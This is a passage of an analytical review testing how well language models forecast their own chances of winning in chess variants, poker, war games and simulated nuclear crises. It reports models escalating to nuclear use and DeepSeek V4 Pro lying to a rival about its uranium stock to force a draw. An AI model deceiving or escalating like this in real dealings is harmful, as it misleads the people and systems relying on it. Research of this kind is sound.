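The uniform guess scored so well only because captures rarely hit the Regent. A score of 0.0203 implies that probably one or two captures in a hundred did. The model's confident captures succeeded about as often, so its confidence seems to have been almost useless for predicting which captures would win.

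Joshi also looked beyond captures and scored every square the model named on every turn after the opening phase in which the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent. The model again did worse than the uniform guess in both batches, and the difference was larger when he counted only later turns.

### How far the result can be trusted

One objection, which Joshi acknowledges, is that captured pieces are less likely than other pieces to be the Regent. A piece is often easy to capture because its owner left it exposed, and players have good reason not to expose a Regent.

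A good forecaster would still have considered why the piece was available and lowered the probability. These games were selected using only the model's own move and the probability it gave in the same answer, whereas selecting games by both players' private claims can make calibrated players look overconfident.

A misunderstanding of the rules could be more damaging to the finding. While the king is the Regent, its owner must get it out of check, as in ordinary chess, so a king that the model can capture at the start of its turn cannot be the Regent. A model with habits from ordinary chess might give an exposed king a high probability of being the Regent, capture it and be wrong every time.

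The paper doesn't break the 62 captures down by piece, so it is unclear how often this happened. If most of the captured pieces were kings, the model was repeating one mistake about the rules, and the result would be much weaker evidence about its forecasts in other games.

The Regent was also very hard to locate. Joshi tried several ways of predicting its location, including a tracker with full access to the game's internal state, and none reliably beat a uniform guess once the rules no longer determined the answer, mainly because the opponent moved its Regent at nearly random times. The model's failure to find the Regent is therefore understandable, but its confidence was still unjustified, because when nobody can tell which of 12 pieces is the target, the right forecast for each is about 8%.

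Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may be bad at stating probabilities in general. Joshi notes that it was the worst calibrated of 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a general test of stated confidence. But he argues that a generally miscalibrated model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of this model's excess Brier score came from its high-confidence captures.

The Brier score squares errors, which weakens that reply. When the predicted event doesn't happen, a forecast of 80% adds 0.64 and a forecast of 10% adds 0.01, so high-confidence mistakes would make up most of the total for almost any overconfident model.

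Results from other models are a better answer to this objection, though the samples are small. Joshi tested three more models, one of them with two limits on output length, including reasoning.

| Model | Captures at 50% confidence or more | Took the Regent | Chance of so few if the true rate were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) | practically zero |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0.6% |
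| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter limit | 24 | 7 (29%) | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer limit | 10 | 4 (40%) | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) | 64% |

The calculation in the last column assumes that captures are independent and that the success rate is the lowest that calibration would allow, so it favors the models. Even so, GPT-5 mini and the first version of Gemini 3 Flash were probably overconfident. The last two rows are consistent with good calibration at a stated 50%, but 8 or 10 captures are too few to establish it. For instance, if Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stated 80%, being right half the time would mean it was poorly calibrated.

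The success rate of 1 in 62 is not typical. The four other configurations in the table were together right in 17 of 56 cases, or 30%. The table is not enough to conclude that stronger models forecast better, because only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear, and the longer limit alone moved Gemini 3 Flash from 29% to 40%.

Joshi also found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer (a valid move and a valid set of probabilities) 89.3% of the time when shown isolated positions, but only 60.9% of the time in real games. For a second model, the rate fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These rates measure how often the answers followed the required format, not how accurate the forecasts were. Still, they mean that many forecasts from real games are missing, especially from late in the game. They are also a reason for caution about *ChessQA* and *Beyond Accuracy*, which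 both test isolated positions.

A model could win even if it was wrong about where the Regent was. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a 70% chance that the Regent was on one square and a 20% chance that it was on another. For ordinary tactical reasons, it then captured a piece on a third square, to which it had given no probability. That piece was the Regent, and the model won.

This seems to reflect a wider mismatch between the model's beliefs and its moves. It made 91 captures when it had named at least two candidate squares, and only 24 were on a square it had named, about what chance would produce. A model's record of wins therefore can't show whether it could predict when it was about to win. Joshi did not ask the model for its chance of winning the game as a whole, and its errors about the Regent don't show that it would have misjudged that chance.

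### Forecasts before a game against a rated opponent

A more direct test would be to ask a model for its chance of winning before it plays an opponent of known strength. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this in chess.

The nearest evidence comes from estimates of playing strength. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines 34 chess engines written by AI coding agents. For 15 of them, the agent also wrote a script to estimate the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Four of these estimates were within 150 points of an external measurement, and the other eleven were 200 to 1,100 points too high.

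Under the Elo system, a player rated *R* should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400))

against an opponent rated *S*, where a draw counts as half. An engine that overrates itself by 200 points would expect to score 50% against an opponent at its supposed level and would actually score 24%. With an error of 1,100 points, it would score less than 1%.

All eleven large errors were overestimates, but the agents were rating programs they had built, not themselves. They based the ratings on test games, so poor testing could explain much of the excess. Two of the four accurate estimates came from scripts that played at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths.

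Results from existing matches could be used to score real win forecasts. Kolasani and colleagues had models play a commercial engine at different skill settings, with 30 games per setting. The strongest model they tested against the engine was o3 at its low reasoning setting, with an estimated rating of 758. That rating implies the following fair forecasts.

| Approximate rating of the engine | Expected score for o3 (low) |
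|---|---|
| 250 | 95% |
| 500 | 82% |
| 750 | 51% |
| 1375 | 3% |

A model that forecast about 73% against every opponent would be too pessimistic in the first two rows and far too optimistic in the last. Games against opponents of such different strengths would test discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is much harder to test when a model plays equal copies of itself.

The forecasts would also have to account for losses unrelated to chess skill. Kolasani and colleagues first had models play an opponent that chose its moves at random, and a model lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid move or command. DeepSeek-R1 was never checkmated, but it lost 60% of its games this way and won only 23%. GPT-4o won 3% and drew 90%. Most people who know the rules would expect to beat a random opponent, and a language model that expected the same of itself could be badly wrong.

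Skill at one game also doesn't reliably predict skill at another. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent at poker in *Game Arena*, but it ranked fourth in chess with a rating of 933, while Gemini 3 Pro led with 1325. These ratings imply an expected score of about 9% for GPT-5.2 against Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2 based its forecast on a general impression that it is a strong model, it would probably overestimate its chances.

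More recent models have also played opponents of known strength. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), each model played 32 games against eight engines. The paper's own model, Queen, rated more than 600 points above the general-purpose model Sol, which the paper converts to an expected win rate of 97.4% for Queen. Sol should therefore put its chance against Queen at about 3%, and it would be useful to know whether it does.

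Such an experiment would only need to add one question before each game, ideally asking the model for its chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Thirty games against an evenly matched opponent would give a standard error of at most about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an error of 23 points, as in the debates, but not one of 10. *Game Arena* ran 40 games for each pair of models, and pooling a model's games against all its opponents would reveal much smaller errors.

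Researchers could question the same models now and score the answers against the games already played, as long as the models had not seen the results in training.

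## Poker: stated chances checked against the cards

In poker, as in chess, the winner is clear, and a computer can calculate a hand's odds from the cards. Several studies have compared language models' estimates with such calculations, but they mostly check estimates of equity, which can be 40 points below a hand's chance of winning.

Most of this work uses Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player who won't match a bet must fold and give up the hand. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot regardless of their cards. Otherwise the best five-card combination wins.

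### Equity, winning the hand, profit and first place

Once two players' cards are known, the remaining 48 cards can form 1,712,304 different sets of shared cards. Denk, in *Poker Heads-Up Pre-Flop Odds*, counts the share of these sets that each hand wins, and averages over all opposing hands to get the odds against a random one. A hand's equity is the share it wins plus half the share it ties. When both players hold three-two, Denk finds that each can win only 0.71% of the time and that they tie 98.57% of the time, so each has an equity of 50%.

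A hand from the 38th tournament of *Poker Arena* shows how much equity depends on what the opponent holds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the ace and queen of hearts, which have about 65% equity against one random hand. Grok 4 had already raised to 300 chips and had 575 left. Claude predicted that Grok would fold to another raise unless it held a pair of jacks or better, or an ace and king, in which case it would bet everything. Claude estimated its own equity against those hands at "about 40%".

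That estimate was too high. Poker Odds Calculator's *AQ vs JJ* gives a suited ace-queen 44% against a pair of jacks, and the same site's *Complete Poker Odds Chart* gives about 30% to a hand with one card above the opponent's pair.

| Grok's possible hand | Ways to hold it | Claude's approximate equity |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of jacks | 6 | 44% |
| Pair of queens | 3 | 30% |
| Pair of kings | 6 | 30% |
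| Pair of aces | 3 | 13% |
| Ace and king | 12 | 28% |
| Any of these | 30 | 30% |

Claude's chance of winning the hand is higher than its equity because Grok might fold. Suppose Claude has 30% equity, Grok folds 60% of the time, and nobody else stays in. Claude then wins 60% of the time without a showdown and 30% of the remaining 40%, or 72% in all, so a win forecast of 72% would be correct.

For the same reason, nobody can work out the chance of winning from the cards alone. Kapadia, in *Apu Kapadia's Too-Good-To-Be-True Nofoldem Holdem Tables for Pre-Flop Odds*, gives the odds for hands that nobody folds, and warns that winning depends on betting, folding and reading opponents. *Rational AI* (2021), which compares human and AI decisions in poker, calls the true probability of winning from one's own cards intractable to calculate.

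Expected profit also depends on the size of the bets. The pot already held 500 chips, which Claude would gain if Grok folded. If Grok instead bet everything and Claude called, the pot would be 1,850 chips, of which Claude would have added 775. With 30% equity, Claude would get back 555 on average and so lose 220. Given a 60% chance that Grok folded, Claude's expected profit compared with folding immediately would be 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 220 = 212 chips. A player who risks 1,000 chips to win 100, however, loses 65 chips on average even with an 85% chance of success.

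Grok folded, GPT-5.4 bet everything, and Claude won the pot, so the result doesn't test Claude's estimate of its equity against Grok.

The chance of finishing first in a tournament also depends on every player's chips and on the hands still to come. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) measures the value of a play by the prize money it is expected to bring, given the players' chips and the payouts. A player close to a prize may do better to fold a hand that would win chips on average.

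### How *Poker Arena* scores stated equity

*Poker Arena*, published in June 2026, seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Each model started every tournament with 1,000 chips. The models wrote a few sentences of private reasoning with every action, and a program searched that reasoning for claims it could check.

The resulting "prediction accuracy" score has three parts. The first, *H*, is how often the model correctly named its own hand after shared cards had appeared, for example as a pair or a flush. The second uses *E*, the average absolute difference between stated and simulated equity. The third, *R*, is the share of the model's explanations that contain terms such as "range" (the set of hands an opponent might hold) or "blocker". The formula is

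score = 0.4*H* + 0.4(1 − *E*/0.5) + 0.2*R*,

where the middle bracket can't go below zero.

The program obtains *E* by comparing the model's stated chance of winning with the share of wins in 1,000 simulated deals of the remaining shared cards. If the model gave no percentage, the program converts its words to one, counting "monster" as 85%, "strong" as 70%, "marginal" as 50%, "weak" as 30%, and "nothing" or "air" as 15%. A model that names 90% of its hands correctly, misses the simulated share of wins by 15 points on average, and uses range terms in 60% of its explanations would score 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.76.

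*E* ignores the direction of errors, so the score can't show whether a model overestimates its chances. Equity also makes up less than half of the score. A model that always named its hand and used range terms would get 0.60 even if its equity estimates were 50 points off.

Converting words to fixed percentages adds errors. Before any shared cards appear, even a pair of aces has only about a 44% chance of beating six random hands. Calling it "strong" is reasonable, but the program would record that as a claim of 70%. Hands also have no single order of strength. Denk gives an example in which a suited ace-two usually beats a suited ten-nine, which usually beats a pair of twos, which usually beats the ace-two.

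It is also unclear which cards the simulation gives the opponents, and the choice can reverse a result. If the simulation gave Claude's opponent a random hand in the example above, the reference equity would be 65%, and Claude's 40% would count as a smaller error than the correct figure of 30%.

Another of the paper's examples shows why the choice matters. Grok, with an ace and an eight, described its hand as "air" and bet twice to make DeepSeek V3.1 fold, which it did. The paper presents this as a bluff, but DeepSeek held only a king and a jack. By the second bet, just 6 of the 44 unseen cards would have put DeepSeek ahead, so Grok's equity against DeepSeek's actual hand was 86%. Grok couldn't see DeepSeek's cards, and calling its own hand weak was sensible, but a simulation using both hands would have recorded Grok as extremely pessimistic.

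In a third example, Kimi K2 held two hearts and the table showed three, so it was right that it had a flush. The paper wrongly says that it mistook a flush draw for a made flush and overrated its hand. The mistake may be only in the write-up, since a program did the scoring.

### Accuracy scores and results

*Poker Arena* shows each model's prediction-accuracy score only on a chart, without the number, so it can't be compared precisely with chips won. The paper does report each model's average across its nine measures of play. Grok had the highest average and finished second in chips, while Claude had the fifth-highest average and won the most chips. In the appendix, the rankings by average and by chips have a correlation of 0.50, although the paper states 0.57. With only seven models, either value could easily arise by chance.

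The results themselves show how far apart winning hands, making a profit and finishing first can be.

| Model | Hands won (of 1,000) | First places (of 50) | Total chips gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 194 | 14 | +15,730 |
| Grok 4 | 190 | 8 | +3,705 |
| GPT-5.4 | 180 | 9 | −1,060 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 146 | 5 | −937 |
| Qwen3-max | 130 | 7 | −2,785 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 4 | −2,095 |
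| Kimi K2 | 63 | 3 | −12,558 |

With seven players, the average share of hands won is one in seven, or 143 per thousand. GPT-5.4 won well above that share and finished first more often than Grok, but it lost chips overall. Claude won four more hands than Grok and gained four times as many chips. More than a fifth of Claude's total came from a single tournament, and its median gain was 75 chips. So a model could correctly predict that it would win more hands than most of its opponents and still be wrong to expect a profit.

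### Beliefs about hidden cards

A different approach is to ask a model what it thinks its opponent holds. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) did this at every decision in five small games, including two simplified forms of poker. It tested three open models over about 1.2 million decisions. The models had 12 to 14 billion parameters, making them far smaller than today's leading models.

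The simplest game was Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players get one card each and can make a single bet. A player's estimated chance of winning a showdown is therefore how likely they think it is that the opponent has a lower card. A player holding the queen starts with a 50% chance, since the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king.

If the opponent then bets, the player holding the queen should lower its estimated chance of winning a showdown to 25%. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, a player bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the probability that the opponent holds the king is now 75%. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting, which give players more information for updating their estimates.

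At each decision, Kingston and colleagues asked the model for its action in one prompt and its beliefs in another. They compared these beliefs with the ones that would be correct against an equilibrium player. The score is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, so lower is better. If a model held a queen and stayed at 50% after a bet, it would score 0.25.

They also scored an imaginary player that held the correct belief at its first decision in each hand and never changed it. The last two columns cover only later decisions, after the opponent had acted again.

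| Model and game | Model, all decisions | Never-updating player, all decisions | Model, later decisions | Never-updating player, later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, Kuhn | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Leduc | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B, Kuhn | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 13B, Leduc | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Kuhn | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
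| Mistral Nemo 12B, Leduc | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At later decisions, only Qwen did better than the never-updating player, and only in Leduc. The models did poorly even though the prompt set out how to update in three steps. With a record of earlier hands, all three models' average errors across the five games grew.

The prompt told the models to assume an opponent that couldn't be exploited, so it was fair to score their answers on that basis, even though not every opponent played at equilibrium. One, for instance, always bet, so its bets gave no information about its cards and a player would have been right not to update on them.

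The models' actions followed their stated beliefs only loosely. In Kuhn poker, Qwen chose the best action given its own belief 63% of the time, Mistral 67% and OLMo 52%, where random choice would give 50%. In Leduc, the rates were 55% to 62%, compared with about 47% for random choice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar mismatch in Regent Chess, where it rarely captured on the squares it had named.

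Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, since the one asking for an action didn't describe the opponent as unexploitable. Some of the agreement is also accidental. In the main runs of Kuhn poker, OLMo always chose the same action when given the same options, whatever card it held. It stopped doing this when Kingston and colleagues allowed a little randomness in its output, but the errors in its beliefs hardly changed.

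Like the error in *Poker Arena*, this measure has no direction, so it doesn't show whether the models underestimated the opposing cards, which would make them overconfident about a showdown. Researchers could check this from the records, which list each stated belief with the correct one. In Kuhn poker, converting both into chances of winning a showdown would take only simple arithmetic.

### Mistakes in poker reasoning

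Some poor estimates come from misreading the game. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models misjudged the strength of a hand, the range of hands an opponent might hold, and pot odds, which compare the cost of a call with the size of the pot. The first two errors distort the estimated chance of winning, while misjudging pot odds can lead to a bad bet even when that estimate is correct.

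Models can also underestimate their hands. GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand has an equity of about 60%. Qwen2.5 3B correctly judged that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised. Inferring its confidence from the raise would have given the wrong answer.

Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini grade the factual accuracy of the models' reasoning from 0 to 2. In Limit Texas Hold'em, which fixes the bet sizes, Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5 72B 1.52 and o4-mini 1.65. Each score is based on 20 explanations, and GPT-4.1 mini also graded itself (1.61), so small differences mean little.

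A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning sounded much more professional after training on expert-style explanations and then on feedback from a poker solver. In Leduc, its grade for following game theory instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but its factual grade rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. Fluent use of terms like "range" and "equity" is therefore poor evidence that a model's numbers are right. *Poker Arena* nevertheless gives credit for using such terms.

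Giving the same base model a solver and an equity calculator helped far more. The model then scored close to the maximum for factual accuracy and won chips on average in both games. But a calculator's answer still depends on which hands the opponent is assumed to hold. In the ace-queen example, changing that assumption can move the answer from 65% to 30%.

### Forecasts made before play

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked language models for their chances of winning a poker match or tournament before it starts. Such forecasts would be easy to score, because the players' chances of finishing first in a seven-player tournament with one winner must average one in seven (14.3%), however unequal their skill. If the average forecast over many tournaments were 30%, the models would be overconfident by almost 16 points.

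Forecasting which model will finish first is much harder. In *Poker Arena*, Claude finished first 14 times and Kimi 3 times, but results at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if all seven models had equal chances. Always stating one in seven would give a Brier score of 0.122. Stating each model's actual rate of first places would improve the score only to 0.118, while always stating 30% would worsen it to 0.147. A short series of tournaments could therefore reveal general overconfidence but would provide little evidence of whether a model's stated chances reflect its skill.

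Two-player matches would test that better. In *Game Arena*, Claude Opus 4.5 won 59% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48% against o3 and 42% against GPT-5.2. Researchers could ask Opus to predict its win rate against each opponent and check whether it ranks the opponents correctly and gets the rates right.

Asking the models for their chances again during a tournament would show whether their forecasts respond to how they are doing. If the players are equally skilled and continue until one has all the chips, a player's chance of finishing first equals its share of the chips, so a model with a tenth of the chips should forecast about 10%. This rule would be only a rough guide for *Poker Arena*, which stopped after 20 hands, but its records of each player's chips after each hand would allow a better estimate. Players that have gone broke should still count in the average, at 0%.

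## Strategy games and simulated crises: what choices reveal about expected victory

Two sides in a conflict can agree to divide the prize instead of fighting over it. Their forecasts of who would win help determine whether they fight, because a side that expects to win will demand more than its opponent wants to give. In several studies, language models could fight or hold back in simulated conflicts. None of these studies collected win forecasts from the models, and the models' choices are a poor substitute for them.

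### When a settlement is possible

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. A thinks it would win with probability *pA* and would pay *cA* to fight, so fighting is worth *pA* − *cA* to A on average. For B, it is worth *pB* − *cB*. Each side will accept any share at least as large as its own figure. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so a settlement that both would accept exists only if

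*pA* + *pB* − *cA* − *cB* ≤ 1.

If both sides put their chances of winning at 50% and would each lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins, each would accept 0.4 of the prize, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. Whenever the two forecasts sum to 100%, any such loss leaves room for a deal.

Suppose both sides held the average forecast that debaters made after their opening speeches, 72.9%. The forecasts would sum to 1.458, so no division of the prize would satisfy both sides unless their joint costs of fighting were at least 0.458, almost half the prize's value. If fighting would cost each side only 0.1, each would demand at least 0.629 of the prize, and they would fight because their demands would add up to more than the whole.

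A failed negotiation doesn't prove that either side was biased, because private information can also make negotiations fail. The players in the number-drawing game are perfectly calibrated, yet in 32% of games no division is acceptable to both if fighting lowers their combined payoff by 0.2 and neither learns anything from the other's offers.

Even when the condition holds, the players may fight if they can't divide the prize or don't trust each other to keep an agreement.

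### Refusing a draw in *Age of LLM*

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a war game in which each player could see only part of the map. A player could win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb on a turn when the opponent didn't. Players could also exchange messages and make three kinds of binding offer. Peace ended the match as a draw, an ultimatum demanded surrender, and a ceasefire banned ordinary attacks for three turns.

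The models almost always turned these offers down, which the scoring could explain without overconfidence. Under the rules in their instructions, a win earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A player with a chance *p* of winning who refuses peace can expect 3*p* points if the match then ends in a win or a loss, which is more than the 1 point for a draw whenever *p* is above one third. Accepting an ultimatum earned half a point, so the same calculation gives a threshold of one sixth.

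| Offer | Accepted | Points for accepting | Refusing pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 of 14 | 1 | 33% |
| Ultimatum | 3 of 59 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Ceasefire | 3 of 46 | none, as play continues | no fixed threshold |

A model would refuse every peace offer whether it always put its chance of winning at 40% or at 95%, so researchers can't tell from the refusals which estimate it made.

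The scoring makes peace hard to justify. A decisive match gives the two players 3 points in total and a draw gives them only 2, so they jointly lose a point by making peace. In the bargaining model, by contrast, a settlement spares them the losses of fighting. If the players agree on the odds and expect a decisive result, at least one of them has a 50% or better chance of winning and should refuse peace. Both should want peace only if their forecasts of winning sum to two thirds or less. That requires pessimism, private information that lowers both players' estimates, or a serious risk that both launch at once and score nothing, though no match ended that way.

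The one accepted peace offer is therefore puzzling. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a working launch site and 24 units of uranium, one short of the 25 it needed for a bomb. It told GLM 5.2 that it already had 25 and that GLM could "accept peace for a draw, or face defeat". GLM had 11 units and accepted, which was sensible if it believed the threat. DeepSeek gave up a probable win, though Ricci presents this as successful deterrence. The offer made sense only if DeepSeek put its chance of winning below one third, perhaps because it couldn't see GLM's uranium, or if it wasn't trying to maximise points.

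Ceasefire decisions are harder to interpret. During a ceasefire, either side could still launch a bomb by using 6 extra uranium, but tanks could no longer attack the launch site. A player that was behind in the uranium race and expected to lose it therefore had good reason to refuse, and its refusal would accompany a low win forecast.

Ricci suggests that the models refused peace because they correctly judged that they could still win. The acceptance rates can't show whether those judgments were correct, but the published replays could be used to test this. If players who refused ultimatums later won much less than a sixth of the time and rarely drew, then refusing lost them points, which would be evidence of overconfidence or of indifference to half a point. The 12 explicit refusals of peace are too few for this test, but there are enough ultimatums to make it worthwhile, although several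 may come from the same match.

The players' messages don't reveal their forecasts either. In matches that ended by nuclear or military victory, a keyword search found threats or boasts in 47 of the eventual losers' 168 late messages and in 46 of the winners' 168, so threats and boasts didn't help predict who would win. Players also have reason to sound confident to their opponents whatever they believe. The debate experiment avoided this problem by keeping bets private.

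### War without misjudged odds

Models can also choose war in a game that has no odds of victory to misjudge. In Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Each agent's outcomes, from best to worst, were:

- attacking while the other did nothing
- both doing nothing
- both attacking
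- doing nothing while the other attacked

An agent can misjudge what the other agent will do, but it can't overestimate its chance of winning the war that follows, because the rules contain no battle with an uncertain winner.

Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
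| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |

The software stopped every game after 10 periods at most, so the last condition changed only what the agents knew. That change alone took Sonnet from no wars in 20 games to 20 wars in 20 games.

Backward induction, or reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning, explains why a known ending can have this effect. In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, and there is no later cooperation to lose, so both agents should attack. If they expect this, restraint in period 9 can't bring peace in period 10, so they should attack in period 9 as well. The same argument applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Of the 80 wars in games with a known ending, 60 began in period 1 and only one in period 10.

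Some models wrote out this argument in their private reasoning. Chupilkin coded the text and found it in 27% of entries when the ending was known and 1% in the two-agent game of unknown length. The coding relies on recurring phrases, so it may miss agents that reasoned the same way in other words.

Both agents preferred lasting peace to a mutual attack, so both could gain from restraint, but neither could commit to it. Messages reduced the number of wars without changing the payoffs, which suggests that they made each agent less likely to expect an attack. That expectation concerns the opponent's behaviour rather than the agent's own chance of winning, and it was sometimes wrong. In 28 of the 80 wars with a known ending, only one agent attacked, leaving the other with its worst outcome.

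### Predicting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, measured such beliefs directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played itself once. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to strategic nuclear war, scored at 1000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

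On every turn, both players completed three phases before either saw the other's choice:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation and the rival's credibility. It also rated its own skill at forecasting, at judging honesty and at reasoning about its own thinking.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and gave its confidence as high, medium or low.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intended action, chose an actual one, which could be different, and explained how the choice fitted its forecast.

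Payne recorded 90 items per turn, but the list of what they cover doesn't include a model's stated chance of winning. The closest item is the model's prediction of its rival's move. The more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that underestimated its rival's aggression would tend to expect too much from its own move.

| Model | Average error (points) | Average lean (points) | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Wins and losses against other models |
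|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 4–8 |

A positive lean means that rivals were more aggressive than the model predicted. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was too optimistic, Gemini was too pessimistic and Claude was close to neutral. The three leans almost cancel out, with an average of less than 2 points when weighted by the number of predictions. These results show no sign of the optimism that nearly all the debaters shared.

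GPT-5.2's optimistic lean may be larger than measured. About 80 of its roughly 280 predictions come from a 40-turn game against its own copy, in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This left little room for large prediction errors. On the other hand, the simulation randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme than the player intended. If Payne measured errors against the final actions, these accidents would make even a good forecaster seem slightly optimistic.

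The share of predictions within 50 points is also a generous measure of accuracy. The lower steps of the ladder are so close together that a prediction of 50 would count as close for any outcome from a return to the starting positions (0) to all-out conventional war (100). Near the top, a prediction that is one step off can be wrong by 150 points.

Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models. That figure averages only the predictions that were too low, so it would be positive for any forecaster that ever underestimated a rival. The overall lean across all predictions is a better measure of optimism.

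#### Did the models know how well they could predict?

Payne compares the models' ratings of their own forecasting with their actual performance only through selected quotations, which can make the ratings look accurate or inaccurate. Payne considers GPT-5.2's self-assessments accurate, and in one game the model wrote that its awareness of uncertainty had not led to "improved predictive performance". But in another game it wrote that it was "not overconfident about forecasting or reading intent", although it made the largest share of severe underestimates.

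Payne has released the full results, so researchers could check whether high-confidence predictions were right more often than others, and whether a model's rating of its own skill reflected its recent errors. This would measure discrimination but couldn't fully measure calibration, because a rating of "high" is not a probability.

Judging forecasts from single games is risky, as the most dramatic failures show. In one, Claude held 3.98 of the 5 points of territory it needed for outright victory with one turn left before a deadline. It described itself as "close to total victory" and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

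Claude misread its opponent, but a high win forecast might still have been reasonable, since one defeat can't show how often a player in Claude's position would win. Leads were far from safe, however, as the lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games.

In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign scored at 725, which was 625 points above the prediction, and an accident then turned it into full nuclear war. *Shall we play a game*, a King's College London essay about the study, describes the prediction as confident, but in the quoted reasoning Gemini calls the conventional move likely and gives no probability.

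#### Why the models never conceded

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training or concern for reputation might explain it. The rules provide a simpler explanation, though confidence in victory is also possible.

A crisis could end in a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or a decision based on territory when time ran out. The players could not end it by agreeing to divide the territory. Because the less aggressive side usually lost territory, a concession moved a player closer to defeat without gaining it anything. A player that cared only about winning should have kept fighting even with a 1% chance of winning. The scenarios added to the pressure, for instance with warnings that allies would defect if a player backed down.

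A model can even escalate because it expects to lose. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a nuclear weapon and won. A player that cares only about winning should escalate if restraint means certain defeat and escalation gives it a 20% chance of winning, even though it will probably still lose.

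Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's chances of winning as well as its behaviour. Against other models, it lost all four games without a scenario deadline and won six of the eight that had one. A forecast of 50% before every game would have matched its overall record, but it would have been too high for the games without a deadline and too low for the games with one. Deadlines may not explain the difference, however. If they had no effect, all six wins would still fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time, and the two kinds of game also had different storylines.

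### Agents that pick their own contests

In Payne's and Ricci's experiments, the models had to play the games they were given. An agent that can choose its contests reveals a little more about whether it expects to win. The closest public example is the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue goals set by AI Digest. In February 2026, the agents were told to "pick challenges where you think you'll beat all the other agents".

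AI Digest's *Challenge each other* describes a contest in which twelve agents were to take turns setting a challenge. They completed three challenges on the first day, and one of the three setters won its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 set a race to extract statistics from an event log, arguing that a small, fast model had the advantage, and won by three seconds. GPT-5.2 won the other two, an essay set by Claude Opus 4.5 and a poem with 12 constraints set by Claude Opus 4.6.

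Three contests are too few to show whether the setters were overconfident. If all 12 agents had equal chances in every challenge, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of the three setters won. If each setter really had a 73% chance of winning, there would still be an 18% chance that at most one did.

The instruction also required every agent to choose something. An agent that expected to lose any contest would still pick the one where it expected to do least badly, so its choice shows how it ranks its skills but not how likely it thinks it is to win. Haiku's explanation gives some information about its reasoning but doesn't include a probability that could be scored.

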